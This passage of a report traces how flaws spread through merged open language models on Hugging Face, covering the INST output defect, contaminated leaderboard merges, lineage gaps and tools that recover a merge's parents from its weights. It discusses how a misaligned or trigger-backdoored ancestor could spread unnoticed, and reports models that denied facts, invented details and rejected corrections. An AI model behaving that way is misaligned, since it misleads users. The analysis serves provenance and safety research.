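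The case is more informative about what would happen if a misaligned model did score well. Its descendants could reach the top of the leaderboard within days, before anyone had examined it, and a later warning on its card would reach only some of the people using those descendants. The disclosed contamination in Turdus didn't deter people, but a card that openly describes a model as malicious might. Makers of merges wanted high scores, and few would want a model that harms its users. The greater danger would be an intermediate merge whose card leaves out the misaligned parent, much as the LeoScorpius card leaves readers unsure of its real parents.

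Misalignment would also be harder to notice than contamination. Users became suspicious of the contaminated merges because 7B models were beating models ten times their size, and users could check by searching public datasets for the test questions. If a misaligned merge had ordinary scores, they would have no similar reason to investigate it.

These lineages show that models with suspect ancestors spread, but give little evidence of how much of an ancestor's behaviour survives. Nobody tested each generation for contamination, and Marcoro14's TruthfulQA score suggests that an inherited advantage can shrink considerably in a merge. A closer parallel to misalignment would be a visible fault that did not raise a model's benchmark scores, such as the text defect that spread among top-ranked merges in 2024.

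## A text defect that spread among top-ranked merges in 2024

In February 2024, several high-scoring 7B merges turned out to fill their answers with "INSTINSTINST". The letters come from Mistral's chat format, which places a pair of markers containing "INST", short for "instruction", around each user message. A model is supposed to read these markers without writing them, but the faulty models wrote them at the beginning of an answer, in the middle, or over and over.

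Unlike contamination, the defect gave a model no advantage on the benchmarks. Users suspected that it came from a single ancestor, NeuralTrix-7B-dpo. Some evidence supports this, but nobody established the cause.

### NeuralTrix and its descendants

CultriX, the amateur who had made MistralTrix and MergeTrix, also made NeuralTrix. *NeuralTrix-7B-dpo* lists OmniBeagle-7B, MBX-7B-v3 and AiMaven-Prometheus as the model's parents. CultriX merged them using a combination of DARE and TIES, then applied DPO with the truthy-dpo dataset. The resulting model averaged 76.15 on the leaderboard, where 75.49 had been enough for first place among 7B models in January.

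Much of that score comes from TruthfulQA. NeuralTrix scored 79.06 on it, 9.13 points more than NeuralBeagle14, which adds 1.52 points to a six-test average. NeuralTrix's overall lead over NeuralBeagle14 was only 1.41 points, so it did slightly worse on the other five tests combined.

Other people started building on NeuralTrix almost immediately. *NeuralTrix 7B dpo* (2024), a page from the open-model host Featherless, gives the model's publication date as February 9, and the first merge in the table came out the next day.

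| Date in 2024 | Model | How its maker produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 9 | NeuralTrix-7B-dpo | Merge of three models, then DPO |
| Feb 10 | NeuTrixOmniBe-7B-model-remix | Merge of NeuralTrix-7B-dpo and OmniBeagleSquaredMBX-v3-7B-v2 |
| Feb 11 | NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO | Merge of the same two models, then DPO |
| Feb 11 | dpo-binarized-NeuralTrix-7B | DPO on NeuralTrix-7B-dpo |
| Feb 14 | NeuralTrix-bf16 | Merge of NeuralTrix-7B-dpo, another NeuralTrix version and a third model |
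| Feb 17 | NeuralTrix-7B-NO-INST | Undocumented |
| Mar 6 | MistInst-v0.2_ochat-3.5-0106_dpo-binarized-NeuralTrix-7B | Merge of dpo-binarized-NeuralTrix-7B and one other model |

The clearest warning is on the card of the February 11 merge, *NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO*, where Kukedlc put "Not for Use - Bug INSTINST in response" above the description. Kukedlc gave a similar warning for *NeuTrix7000-7b-DPO*, a second model made from the same recipe. *NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO* uses the usual slerp settings, which take about half of the weights from each parent. One parent is NeuralTrix, and the other, judging by its name, also descends from OmniBeagle and MBX, two of NeuralTrix's parents. If so, the merge added little that was unrelated to NeuralTrix.

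CultriX's only addition to NeuralTrix's own card was a request to read Liangmingxin's discussion thread, "The model is not performing well." CultriX then uploaded *NeuralTrix-7B-NO-INST* on February 17. The name suggests an attempted repair, but the model has no card explaining what changed. On April 8, Stark2008 reported in *INST* that a copy of NeuralTrix-bf16 "still generates 'INSTINSTINST'".

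The user eren23 had trained NeuralTrix further with DPO, and Featherless' *MistInst v0.2 ochat 3.5 0106 dpo binarized NeuralTrix 7B* (2024) lists a merge that Eric111 made from that model more than two weeks after the NO-INST upload. It is unclear whether Eric111 knew about the defect or whether this merge had it.

Users also found the defect in models less obviously connected to NeuralTrix. In the thread *INST problem?*, Slayery asked whether OGNO-7B had the same fault as "all others that have traces of neuraltrix", and another post confirmed that it did. In *INST spamming issue*, a thread about a model called Calme, Varkoyote described the same symptom and reported seeing it in Experiment26 and a few other high-ranked models.

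### How a faulty model could score 68.54 on GSM8K

GSM8K was the only leaderboard test with written answers, so only it could have revealed the defect. NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO scored 68.54 on it, which is 904 correct answers out of 1,319. This was ordinary for a top merge, as Turdus had scored 67.70 and NeuralMarcoro14-7B 70.74. NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO could not have done this well if it had often written INST before finishing a calculation. Either the defect was rare under test conditions, or it appeared where it didn't affect the score.

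The leaderboard did not use chat formats when testing models. When a user raised this in winddude's *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, a maintainer called it "a known limitation of the leaderboard". A chat app set to Mistral's format puts INST markers into every prompt. If models repeated the markers because they saw them in the prompt, the leaderboard's tests would not have triggered the fault.

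Each GSM8K question also came after five worked examples, which gave the model a pattern to continue with no INST in it. The software then cut off the answer at the first colon or the word "Question", and scored only the final number. A model could therefore write the right number, follow it with a string of INSTs, and still be marked correct.

The leaderboard scores are for the models as their makers uploaded them, but many of the complaints were about compressed copies. This is one reason to doubt that the fault was simply inherited.

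### Inheritance, quantization or a missing template

Most people who run a 7B model at home use a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. NeuralTrix has 7.24 billion weights, which take up about 14.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. janhq's *neuraltrix-7b-dpo-GGUF* contains quantized copies in GGUF, a file format that many apps for running models locally use. These copies range from 3.52 to 5.13 gigabytes, or roughly four to six bits per weight.

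Slayery thought that only the GGUF files had the defect. Someone in the thread then quantized OGNO-7B and found the defect, and another user reproduced the loop with a five-bit version. Calme's maker also saw no INST in the original model. Quantization therefore probably contributed to the defect, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People quantize nearly every popular open model, so if rounding the weights were enough to cause the defect, it should have been common in Mistral models generally.

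The two explanations are compatible. NeuralTrix may have passed on a slightly raised probability of writing INST, too low to matter at full precision. Rounding the weights changes all of a model's probabilities slightly, which could at some point make INST the most likely next piece of text. Once INST is in the text the model is continuing, another INST becomes more likely, and a loop can start. This would explain both the connection to NeuralTrix and the clean results from unquantized models, though nobody tested it.

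Calme's maker instead suspected a missing chat template, a small piece of code stored with a model that specifies how to mark the user's and the model's turns. Calme had none, so the GGUF version had been converted without one, and the maker offered to repair it. Varkoyote still got INST after trying many settings, although it isn't clear whether this was with a repaired file. Varkoyote and another user with the same problem had also set the app to Mistral's format by hand. A missing template matters much less when the app supplies the format, unless Mistral's format was the wrong one for that model.

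The comparisons between quantized and original models don't show whether quantization caused the fault, because the setups also differed in other ways. Calme's maker ran the original in Hugging Face's software with a default template, while one user who saw the fault ran the model in LM Studio, a desktop app. A proper test would keep the app, prompt and sampling settings the same and change only the precision. Running it on NeuralTrix, its three parents and a few descendants would also show where the fault began. The person who quantized OGNO-7B wanted to find "the root model", but none of these reports describes such a test.

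The evidence for inheritance is also incomplete. Kukedlc's two faulty models had the same parents and the same DPO data, so they amount to little more than one observation. The February 10 merge combined the same parents without the later DPO, so it could have shown whether that training was responsible. Featherless' *NeuTrixOmniBe 7B model remix* (2024) gives the merge's average as 76.30, slightly above the DPO version's, but doesn't mention INST. Even if the descendants inherited the fault from NeuralTrix, it might have come from one of NeuralTrix's parents or from CultriX's DPO.

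The symptom also does not prove that a model descends from NeuralTrix. In *Model gives itself instructions and keeps going and going and going?*, a user describes a model that finished its task and then wrote new instructions for itself, including INST markers. This differs from a bare string of INSTs, but it shows that the markers can leak into a model's output in more than one way. Experiment26, one of the models with the INST fault, has no documented parents.

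### Experiment26 and the request to hide its scores

Experiment26 was one of a series of high-scoring 7B models by yam-peleg. In *Temporary removal of models for investigation*, yam-peleg responded to the complaints by asking Hugging Face to remove the models' scores from the top of the leaderboard while the models were checked for contamination and overfitting. A maintainer agreed and asked for links to the files that recorded each submission. The maintainer received no links and closed the request for inactivity.

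Another user later asked in the same thread whether the investigation had found anything and whether the models were safe to use in merges. People had already built merges and fine-tunes on them. The thread ends with that user's question. yam-peleg's card for *Experiment26-7B* describes a test of a new training and evaluation pipeline, but it doesn't list any parent models or training data and includes no warning. The model still had 176 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026.

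The complaints about Experiment26 went beyond stray letters. In yam-peleg's *Requested to temporary hide the models from the leaderboard*, a user, apparently Phil337, said the model refused to accept corrections. The user told it that Cathy is faster than Jack and Jack is faster than Tom, and asked whether Tom is faster than Cathy. When it got this wrong, the user explained how to work out the answer. The model then mixed up who was faster than whom and still maintained that nobody could be certain. GPT-3.5 failed a similar question at first but accepted the correction.

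The same user thought Experiment26 wrote better stories than any other Mistral model they had tried, and doubted that yam-peleg had contaminated it on purpose. They theorized that stubbornness itself raised the TruthfulQA score.

### AlphaMonarch's denials

Phil337 made the same argument about Labonne's AlphaMonarch-7B, which scored 77.91 on TruthfulQA. In *An artificially high TruthfulQA, ironically, makes LLMs less truthful*, Phil337 reported that the model denied well-known facts and invented details to support its denials. To check for censorship, Phil337 asked about an actress's nude scenes, and the model claimed that there were none. When Phil337 named two films, the model falsely replied that she had not been in one of them and accused Phil337 of spreading misinformation.

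TruthfulQA can reward this because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. A model that denied every claim would be right about the false ones, and its errors on true ones would hardly affect its score if the test contained few of them. One participant in the thread compared this to measuring precision without recall, that is, checking whether the claims a model affirms are true without checking how many true claims it affirms.

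Labonne couldn't reproduce the problem and said that AlphaMonarch listed the films correctly. He considered TruthfulQA the worst of the available benchmarks and attributed the high score to contaminated merges and to DPO, which tends to inflate it. Phil337 had used a four-bit copy and settings that made the model nearly always choose its most likely next word. That could explain their different results, but older Mistral models that Phil337 had tested at the same precision didn't have the problem.

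Phil337 suspected that many of the newer models shared an ancestor or a training dataset that had taught them to deny things. DPO is at least as plausible a cause, since similar training could have produced the same behavior in several models independently. *Stubbornly Avoids and Sticks to Hallucinations* describes another DPO-trained model with a high TruthfulQA score that stuck to its mistakes in much the same way. The evidence is limited to a few users' private tests, and nobody compared AlphaMonarch with its parents on the same questions.

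Labonne agreed that the existing benchmarks didn't measure the behaviour. He offered to evaluate his future models on Phil337's questions if Phil337 turned them into a benchmark, but Phil337 was reluctant to publish them in case they ended up in training data.

### Visible and hidden faults

If NeuralTrix's descendants did inherit the INST defect, it spread without improving any of their benchmark scores, because the model that carried it scored well for other reasons. A misaligned trait could spread the same way if the model carrying it were competitive. If quantization or a bad template alone caused the defect, the case is not evidence about inheritance, but it still shows that a model can rank near the top while many of its users find it broken.

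The INST defect was very easy to notice. Kukedlc withdrew support for two models because of it, and CultriX apparently tried to fix it within eight days. A model that gave subtly bad advice would show no such obvious sign, and the dispute over AlphaMonarch is a better guide to how people might react to one. One persistent user noticed a pattern by asking questions whose answers they already knew, while the model's maker tried the same kind of question and saw nothing wrong. A trait that appeared only in response to a trigger would be even harder to find.

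If rounding the weights can bring out a behaviour that the original model doesn't show, as the reports about quantized copies suggest, then testing the original for safety isn't enough. Testers would also have to examine the compressed versions that people run, in the apps and with the chat formats they use.

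## How many open models are merges, and how many name their parents

Users who tried to trace contamination or the INST defect to its source had to piece together each model's ancestry from model cards, model names and old messages. Hugging Face has a base_model field for recording a model's parents, but uploaders leave it empty for most models, which also makes merges hard to count. In the largest leaderboard sample with lineage data, about 28 percent of models were merges. Across all of Hugging Face, merges are much rarer than fine-tunes, and in 2025 they accounted for 1.3 percent of downloads among the most popular models.

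### The base_model field

An uploader can list a model's direct parents in the base_model field of its card. These entries become searchable tags, with separate tags for fine-tunes and merges. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Hugging Face once organized volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60 percent of models on the hub have no documentation and that fewer than 30 percent name their parent, which leaves more than 70 percent with no named parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the paper but, as others do, misreport the 60 percent figure as the share of models that document no parent.

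The 60 percent figure seems to come from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), for which some of the same researchers examined over 800,000 models. About 36 percent had no card. The researchers used a language model to read the remaining cards and found that about a third had no useful information about the pretrained model. Together, these two groups made up about 60 percent of all models. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models, or at most about a fifth of all models, named their actual parent. Many cards named only the original base model. This is almost no help for a merge, since "based on Mistral 7B" is true of most of the contaminated and faulty merges described above.

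*TensorDex* (2026) reports a later survey, from March 2026, that counted tags instead of reading cards.

| Survey | Models counted | What the survey looked for | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* | Over 800,000 | A card that names the actual parent | About 20% at most |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Over 1.5 million | A named parent | Under 30% |
| *TensorDex* | 2,751,212 | A tag for the model's family | 25.8% |

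Lineage information is more common among popular models, but most of them still lack it. According to *TensorDex*, it was missing for 54.3 percent of the most downloaded fifth of models, compared with over 88 percent of those below the 40th percentile for downloads. Some existing entries are wrong because people copy metadata from other repositories.

These percentages don't show how many merges have undocumented parents. Some models without a tag were trained from scratch, so they have no parent to name. Merges may also be better documented than the average model, because mergekit writes a model card listing each merge's direct parents.

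*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed developers and found that only 27.9 percent of those who publish models, and 31.4 percent of those who use them in software, had been able to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse. Among the publishers, 36 percent said the lack of clear links between models and their parents was an obstacle, and 34 percent named the lack of a standard format.

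### The merge tag and the decision to hide merges

The leaderboard labeled merges separately. Around the end of 2023, ajibawa-2023 complained in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* that people worked on a full fine-tune, only for someone else to merge it and rank higher. The maintainers didn't want a separate leaderboard, because some merges were good models, and suggested a merge category instead. Daniel van Strien, Hugging Face's librarian, started adding a "merge" tag to models on the hub, and anyone could propose adding it to others.

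Some users in the thread wanted Hugging Face to require every submission to state its lineage, so that people could trace a problem to its source. One supporter conceded that this wouldn't stop anyone from lying. Another user, brucethemoose, doubted that uploaders who barely wrote model cards would bother. The maintainers left the tag voluntary and relied on people's good faith.

The leaderboard then began hiding tagged merges unless a visitor chose to show them, which gave makers a reason to leave the tag off. In early 2024, a volunteer called adamo1139 opened the thread *Flagging models with incorrect tags* and looked for untagged merges with the maintainer clefourrier. Their rule required anyone who fine-tuned a merge to tag the result as a merge too. One model on adamo1139's list, neuronovo-7B-v0.3, descended from the merge GML-Mistral-merged-v1 through three rounds of fine-tuning, with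 MistralTrix as an intermediate model. Another was a merge of two merges, and a third came from a merge whose maker had named only two of its parent models.

The flags had both false positives and false negatives. Hugging Face's script flagged SUS-Chat-34B as a merge, although its developers had fine-tuned it directly from a base model, and at first there was no way to remove a mistaken flag. Another user filtered the leaderboard to show only pretrained models and found mostly untagged combinations of existing ones.

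adamo1139 also suspected that some makers had started withholding details to avoid being caught. The card for WestSeverus-7B-DPO, apparently the same WestSeverus that went into supermario_v2, had no information about how its maker produced it. The maker of WestLake-7B-v2 dismissed questions about its data by calling it proprietary.

When adamo1139 asked for a minimum level of disclosure, clefourrier still saw no good way to enforce one beyond the existing checks on a model card's length and some of its metadata. clefourrier added that large developers were publishing less and less about their own models, and that hobbyists therefore didn't feel they had to do more. A compulsory field might not have changed much, since an uploader could have filled it with only the base model's name.

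In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369, who had made several merges that reached first place, objected that few people saw them because the leaderboard hid merges by default. The leaderboard grouped merges with flagged and deleted models, which gate369 thought made merging look disreputable. It still showed mixture-of-experts models, although hobbyists often assembled these from existing models by keeping each one's weights and adding a component that chooses between them.

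clefourrier answered that the underlying problem was lineage. The maker of an ordinary fine-tune knows which base model and which new data went into it, but the leaderboard now had "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". Such models were easy to contaminate by accident, and after a few rounds their scores often didn't carry over to actual use. clefourrier also thought that most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune, and weren't interested in merges whose data and licences were hard to trace.

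Hiding merges probably meant that fewer ordinary users found them through the leaderboard. It would have had much less effect on people looking for merge parents, who could switch the merges back on.

### Merges on the second leaderboard

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six of the leaderboard's tests with harder ones. Some models moved as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Large official models topped the first new ranking, with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct leading at 43.02 points out of 100, ahead of Meta's Llama 3-70B-Instruct at 36.67. One of the new tests, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as using no capital letters, which a model that kept writing INST would have failed.

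People kept making and submitting merges. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected 2,934 models from the second leaderboard to test whether a model's relatives help predict its scores. They identified parents from base_model tags and, where available, from configuration files that merge makers uploaded. They also looked separately at descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, a popular base model from Alibaba.

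| Sample | Merges | Fine-tunes | Base models or unknown lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,934 models | 827 (28%) | 966 (33%) | 1,141 (39%) |
| 143 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | 81 (57%) | 62 (43%) | 0 |

The 57 percent is high partly because the sample included only models with a known connection to Qwen2.5-7B, which left out models of unknown lineage. Leaving models of unknown lineage out of the full sample as well raises its share of merges from 28 to 46 percent. Both samples also consist of models entered in a public competition, where merges are likely to be much more common than on the rest of the hub.

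However, these figures understate how many models have a merge somewhere in their ancestry. Tamura and colleagues define a fine-tune as a model trained further from a single parent. NeuralBeagle14, which Labonne made by applying DPO to a merge, would therefore count as a fine-tune, although the maintainers' rule required a merge tag for such models. Some makers also ignored the rule. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that makers had described some models as merges but not submitted them as merges. He or she linked to one 32B example and said there were more in the top 50. The maintainers offered to flag any that users reported.

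The study's results suggest that a model's relatives give some information about its performance. Across the full sample, predictions made by averaging the results of a model's close relatives had a correlation of 0.52 with its actual results. Among the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, which are all related, the correlation was 0.37. These correlations are not direct evidence about misalignment.

### How deep the family trees go

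*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of family trees on the hub, covering 1.86 million models. Some of the trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Each generation is one declared step of any kind from parent to child, so a series of fine-tunes counts the same as a series of merges.

Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their main analysis, partly because they found them much rarer than other derived models and partly because their methods needed trees in which each model has one parent. To measure depth, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge, so the longest true line of descent could exceed 40 generations. A model organism listed as the second parent would also be missing from the merge's ancestry in such a tree, even if it had contributed half of the weights.

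They suggest that if merging becomes more popular, it could eventually join nearly all models on the hub into one family. Ordinary merges seem unlikely to do this, because they need parents with the same base model and so mostly connect models that are already related.

Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. Cards have become more common, and 67 percent of the models in the study had one, but about 30 percent of derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated.

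In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to fill some of the gaps in the records of 317,133 language models. For more than half, the makers hadn't stated whether they used fine-tuning, merging or some other method. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the missing method from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With these predictions, the number of chains they could follow rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had looked isolated turned out to belong to longer sequences.

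This supports the impression from the leaderboard threads that people often merge models and then train or merge the results again, but the new labels are a classifier's guesses.

It is also hard to tell how many parents a typical merge has. Laufer and colleagues kept only one parent per merge when they measured depth, and Tamura and colleagues counted each model's parents and children together. Individual merges range from two parents to the fourteen in EmbeddedLLM's first merge, and most of the recipes described so far had two or three.

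### How many people download merges

Counting models gives a copy that nobody uses the same weight as a model with a million users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) looked at downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They hired people to examine 2,875 models for details such as how developers had made each one. These models had each been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, and together they accounted for about half of all downloads.

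Merges received 3.8 percent of the downloads in this group in 2023, 1.4 percent in 2024 and 1.3 percent in 2025. The high figure for 2023 probably doesn't reflect the wave of 7B merges, which began late that year. The sample covers models of every type, and in 2023 image generators had 28 percent of downloads and text generators 11 percent. The decline is therefore weak evidence that interest in merged language models has fallen.

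The true share of people running merged language models could be higher than 1.3 percent. Most hobbyist merges would never have been among a week's 200 most downloaded models. The labellers also recorded only the last step in making each model, so a quantized copy of a merge would count as quantized, not merged. In the most recent year, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for instance by quantizing them, accounted for over 22 percent of downloads. Most of what they repackage is probably not merged, but the study's data don't show how much is.

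Longpre and colleagues also report that 7 percent of downloads went to models that developers had derived in two or more rounds. This total is rough, because the same chart gives second-round shares of 7 percent for further pretraining, 5 percent for adapter training and 4 percent for fine-tuning, which fit a total of 7 percent only if the groups overlap almost completely. The total also includes models made without any merging, such as quantized fine-tunes, so it doesn't measure repeated merging.

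Horwitz and colleagues give a more favourable picture of merges. In their map of about 63,000 documented models, merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Merged language models had on average 30 percent more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent. This could be because merging helps, or because people merge already promising models. A merge with few downloads of its own can still be influential if others build on it, as happened with the short-lived leaders of the first leaderboard.

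### Merging after the leaderboard

Hugging Face closed the second leaderboard in early 2025. People still publish merges on the hub, which had 2.9 million repositories by July 2026, and visitors can filter models by the merge tag. Bin Adil and Aamir describe merging in 2026 as a large and active subculture, but this is an impression, and there still seems to be no reliable count of the merges on the hub. It is also unclear where people who make merges now compare their models, or whether any single ranking influences them as strongly as the old leaderboard did.

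The leaderboard's closure has probably made it harder for one flawed model to enter dozens of merges within weeks, because people no longer choose parents from the same public list. But users also relied on the leaderboard's forum to discuss suspicious models and work out which ones were related. If a misaligned model got into a popular merge today, fewer people might build on it, but those who noticed a problem would have no obvious place to find each other.

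## Reconstructing a merged model's parents from its weights

Even when a model's card is blank, its weights contain evidence of its ancestry. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly and merging mixes existing ones, so a descendant stays close to the models it came from. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a tool that uses a small sample of a merged model's weights to estimate how much each parent contributed. But it needs a list of possible parents, so it is much less useful for finding a misaligned ancestor that nobody suspects.

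### Family trees from weight distances

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* presents a method called MoTHer, which starts by measuring the Euclidean distance between every pair of models' weights in each layer and averaging it over the layers. In a test family of 21 image models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of generations between two models.

A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. For this, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. With w for the weights in a layer and μ for their mean:

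kurtosis = mean of (w − μ)⁴ / [mean of (w − μ)²]²

Kurtosis tended to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so of two related models, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. MoTHer adds a penalty to any link whose parent has the lower kurtosis, then searches for the tree with the smallest total distance.

MoTHer got 83 to 100 percent of the links right on image models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. It did much worse on models from the hub. Horwitz and colleagues found that it identified the right parent for 33 percent of models descended from Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19 percent of those from Llama-3.2-1B and 51 percent of those from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.

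*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is easier to tell which of two models is the parent when a third related model is available. Suppose two fine-tunes have moved equally far from their base in perpendicular directions. The directions from the base to the two fine-tunes have a cosine of 0, while the directions from one fine-tune to the base and to the other fine-tune are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71. Among real language models, the average cosine was 0.02 when measured from a parent and 0.55 when measured from a child. One version of this test identified the base model in all 16 language-model families, while MoTHer found it in three.

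### Why merges don't fit a tree

A tree gives each model only one parent, so it cannot fully represent a merge. A merge can also cause a method that relies on distances to infer the wrong parents. Suppose A and B are fine-tunes that have each moved a distance of 1 from their base in perpendicular directions, and C is their equal average. C is then 0.71 away from A, from B and from the base. Linking the base to A and B, and C to one of them, gives a total distance of 2.71, while linking C to the base, A and B gives only 2.12. The tree with the shortest total distance therefore runs from the base to C and makes A and B the children of their own merge.

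Horwitz and colleagues allow a model to have several parents, and they use upload dates to avoid such reversals. In 99.73 percent of documented pairs, the parent was uploaded before the child. Their method correctly identified 79 to 85 percent of parents in the three families where MoTHer had performed poorly. But it copies a merge's parents from the model card when they are listed there. Otherwise, the method as published picks only one parent, so it can't reconstruct an undocumented merge.

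Other studies simplify merges in similar ways. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge. Li and colleagues tested merges of two fine-tunes of the same base model. When given one extra related model for comparison, their method correctly identified the merge as a descendant of the base about 96 to 97 percent of the time, but it did not identify the two fine-tunes.

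Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, used only the probabilities that models assign to text, not the models' weights. They matched 74 percent of models to the right parent when they had the original training examples. However, they excluded merges and assumed that no intermediate models were missing. That assumption does not hold on the hub, where Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models (nearly 5 percent) had been deleted.

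MoTHer includes a small experiment with merges. It averaged pairs of image models, fine-tuned the results and correctly identified both parents every time. But these parents came from separate pretraining runs, so their weights had almost nothing in common, and a model that wasn't a parent had a cosine similarity of about zero with the merge. The parents of a community merge usually share a base, so every other fine-tune of that base is also very similar to the merge.

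### How modelDNA samples a model

modelDNA downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model's roughly 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring weights from each weight matrix. The positions of the blocks depend on the matrix's role, layer and size but not on its contents, so modelDNA samples any two models of the same shape in the same places. It stores the samples and some summary statistics as a weight fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes.

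A basic scan compares a model's fingerprint with those of 37 base models. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the scan on 13 models whose developers had documented their origins. The scan picked the right base for each and produced no false matches among 107 wrong pairings. It also works on many of the quantized files that people run at home. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

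The scan labels a model as a likely merge only if it matches two different families, so it will miss most community merges. When Bin Adil and Aamir scanned AlphaMonarch, Labonne's model with the disputed denials, the scan correctly matched it to the Mistral family but didn't label it as a merge. To find a merge's parents, the user has to supply the candidates and run a separate calculation.

### Recovering the shares

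Linear averaging treats every weight in the same way, so the formula that holds for the whole model also holds for any sample of it. With y for the merge's sampled weights, x₀, x₁ and so on for those of the candidates, and α for their unknown shares:

y = α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ

Each sampled weight gives one equation. With about half a million equations and only a few unknowns, least squares can find the shares that leave the smallest total squared error.

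Task arithmetic has the same form if the base model is one of the candidates. For two fine-tunes:

θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)θ₀ + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂

Slerp is almost linear for such similar parents, while TIES and DARE fit the equation only approximately.

Ordinary least squares nevertheless gives unreliable answers, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, because the candidates are too similar. Fine-tunes of one base typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. At 0.99, two vectors of equal length differ by only 14 percent of that length. The calculation is therefore fitting almost entirely the shared base, which every candidate matches about equally well, so small errors can greatly change the estimated shares.

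Their solution is to require the shares to add up to one. This means that α₀ = 1 − α₁ − … − αₙ, and substituting it into the first equation gives:

y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₙ(xₙ − x₀)

The part that all the models share has now cancelled out. If x₀ is the base, the differences on the right are samples of the fine-tunes' task vectors. Task vectors from separate training runs are usually close to perpendicular, so each one accounts for something the others can't.

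The toy model used earlier to compare merging methods shows how little of a merge the calculation needs. Fine-tune A changed the base's first and third weights by +0.6 and +0.4, and fine-tune B changed them by +0.2 and −0.8. In their equal average, these weights differ from the base by +0.4 and −0.2. With a and b for the two shares:

0.6a + 0.2b = 0.4

0.4a − 0.8b = −0.2

The only solution is a = b = 0.5, which is the recipe. The calculation never used the other two weights.

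For the toy TIES merge, fitting all four weights gives shares of about 0.50 for A and 1.15 for B, although the recipe weighted them equally. B gets more because TIES favours larger changes. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the irregularities of TIES and DARE to increase the error of the fit without biasing the shares. That may hold for parents with changes of similar size, but the toy example shows it isn't guaranteed.

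A good fit is also not enough to show that a model is a merge, because adding a second candidate nearly always reduces the error a little. modelDNA therefore measures what share of the best single candidate's error the mixture removes. The share is close to 100 percent for an exact merge, about 40 percent for a merge fine-tuned afterwards, and about 25 percent for a fine-tune that isn't a merge. The tool labels a model as a merge only at 30 percent or above. That threshold leaves little room for error with models like NeuralBeagle14, which Labonne trained further after merging.

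### Tests on merges with published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on three models whose makers had published their recipes. In the first, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the shares of the two parents vary from layer to layer. For the attention layers, which let the model combine information from different parts of a text, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values and were never off by more than 0.048. For the other main type of layer, the correlation was 0.970, and the main error was in the first layer, where the two parents were almost identical, so no method could have told their shares apart.

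For the model as a whole, modelDNA estimated parent shares of 0.644 and 0.356, although the published curves average about half for each parent. The difference may not be an error, because with two parents the overall estimate is an average of the layers' shares, weighted by the squared distance between the parents in each layer. One parent can therefore get more than half if its share is larger in the layers where the parents differ most. The mixture's error was 78 percent lower than the best single parent's, so the tool labeled NeuralPipe a merge.

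The second test was Monarch-7B, which Labonne made with a combination of DARE and TIES. mlabonne's *Monarch-7B* gives the recipe:

| Ingredient | Published share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0 | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| NeuBeagle-7B | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0 | −0.01 |

The estimates were within 0.011 of the recipe, but the tool classified the result as ambiguous because the fitted mixture had only 21.9 percent less error than the best single parent. Many models that aren't merges would show a larger reduction. One reason the reduction was so small is that DARE had randomly deleted about 40 percent of each parent's changes, which made the typical error in a single change about 0.8 times as large as the change itself.

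The other reason is that the task vectors of two of the parents had a correlation of 0.987. Their training had changed the base in almost the same way, so either one alone would explain much of what the other added. This is direct evidence that the parents of a leaderboard merge could be closely related, which users could otherwise only infer from names and model cards. Whichever two parents these were, together they had at least 64 percent of the mixing weight, so anything they had both inherited was hardly diluted.

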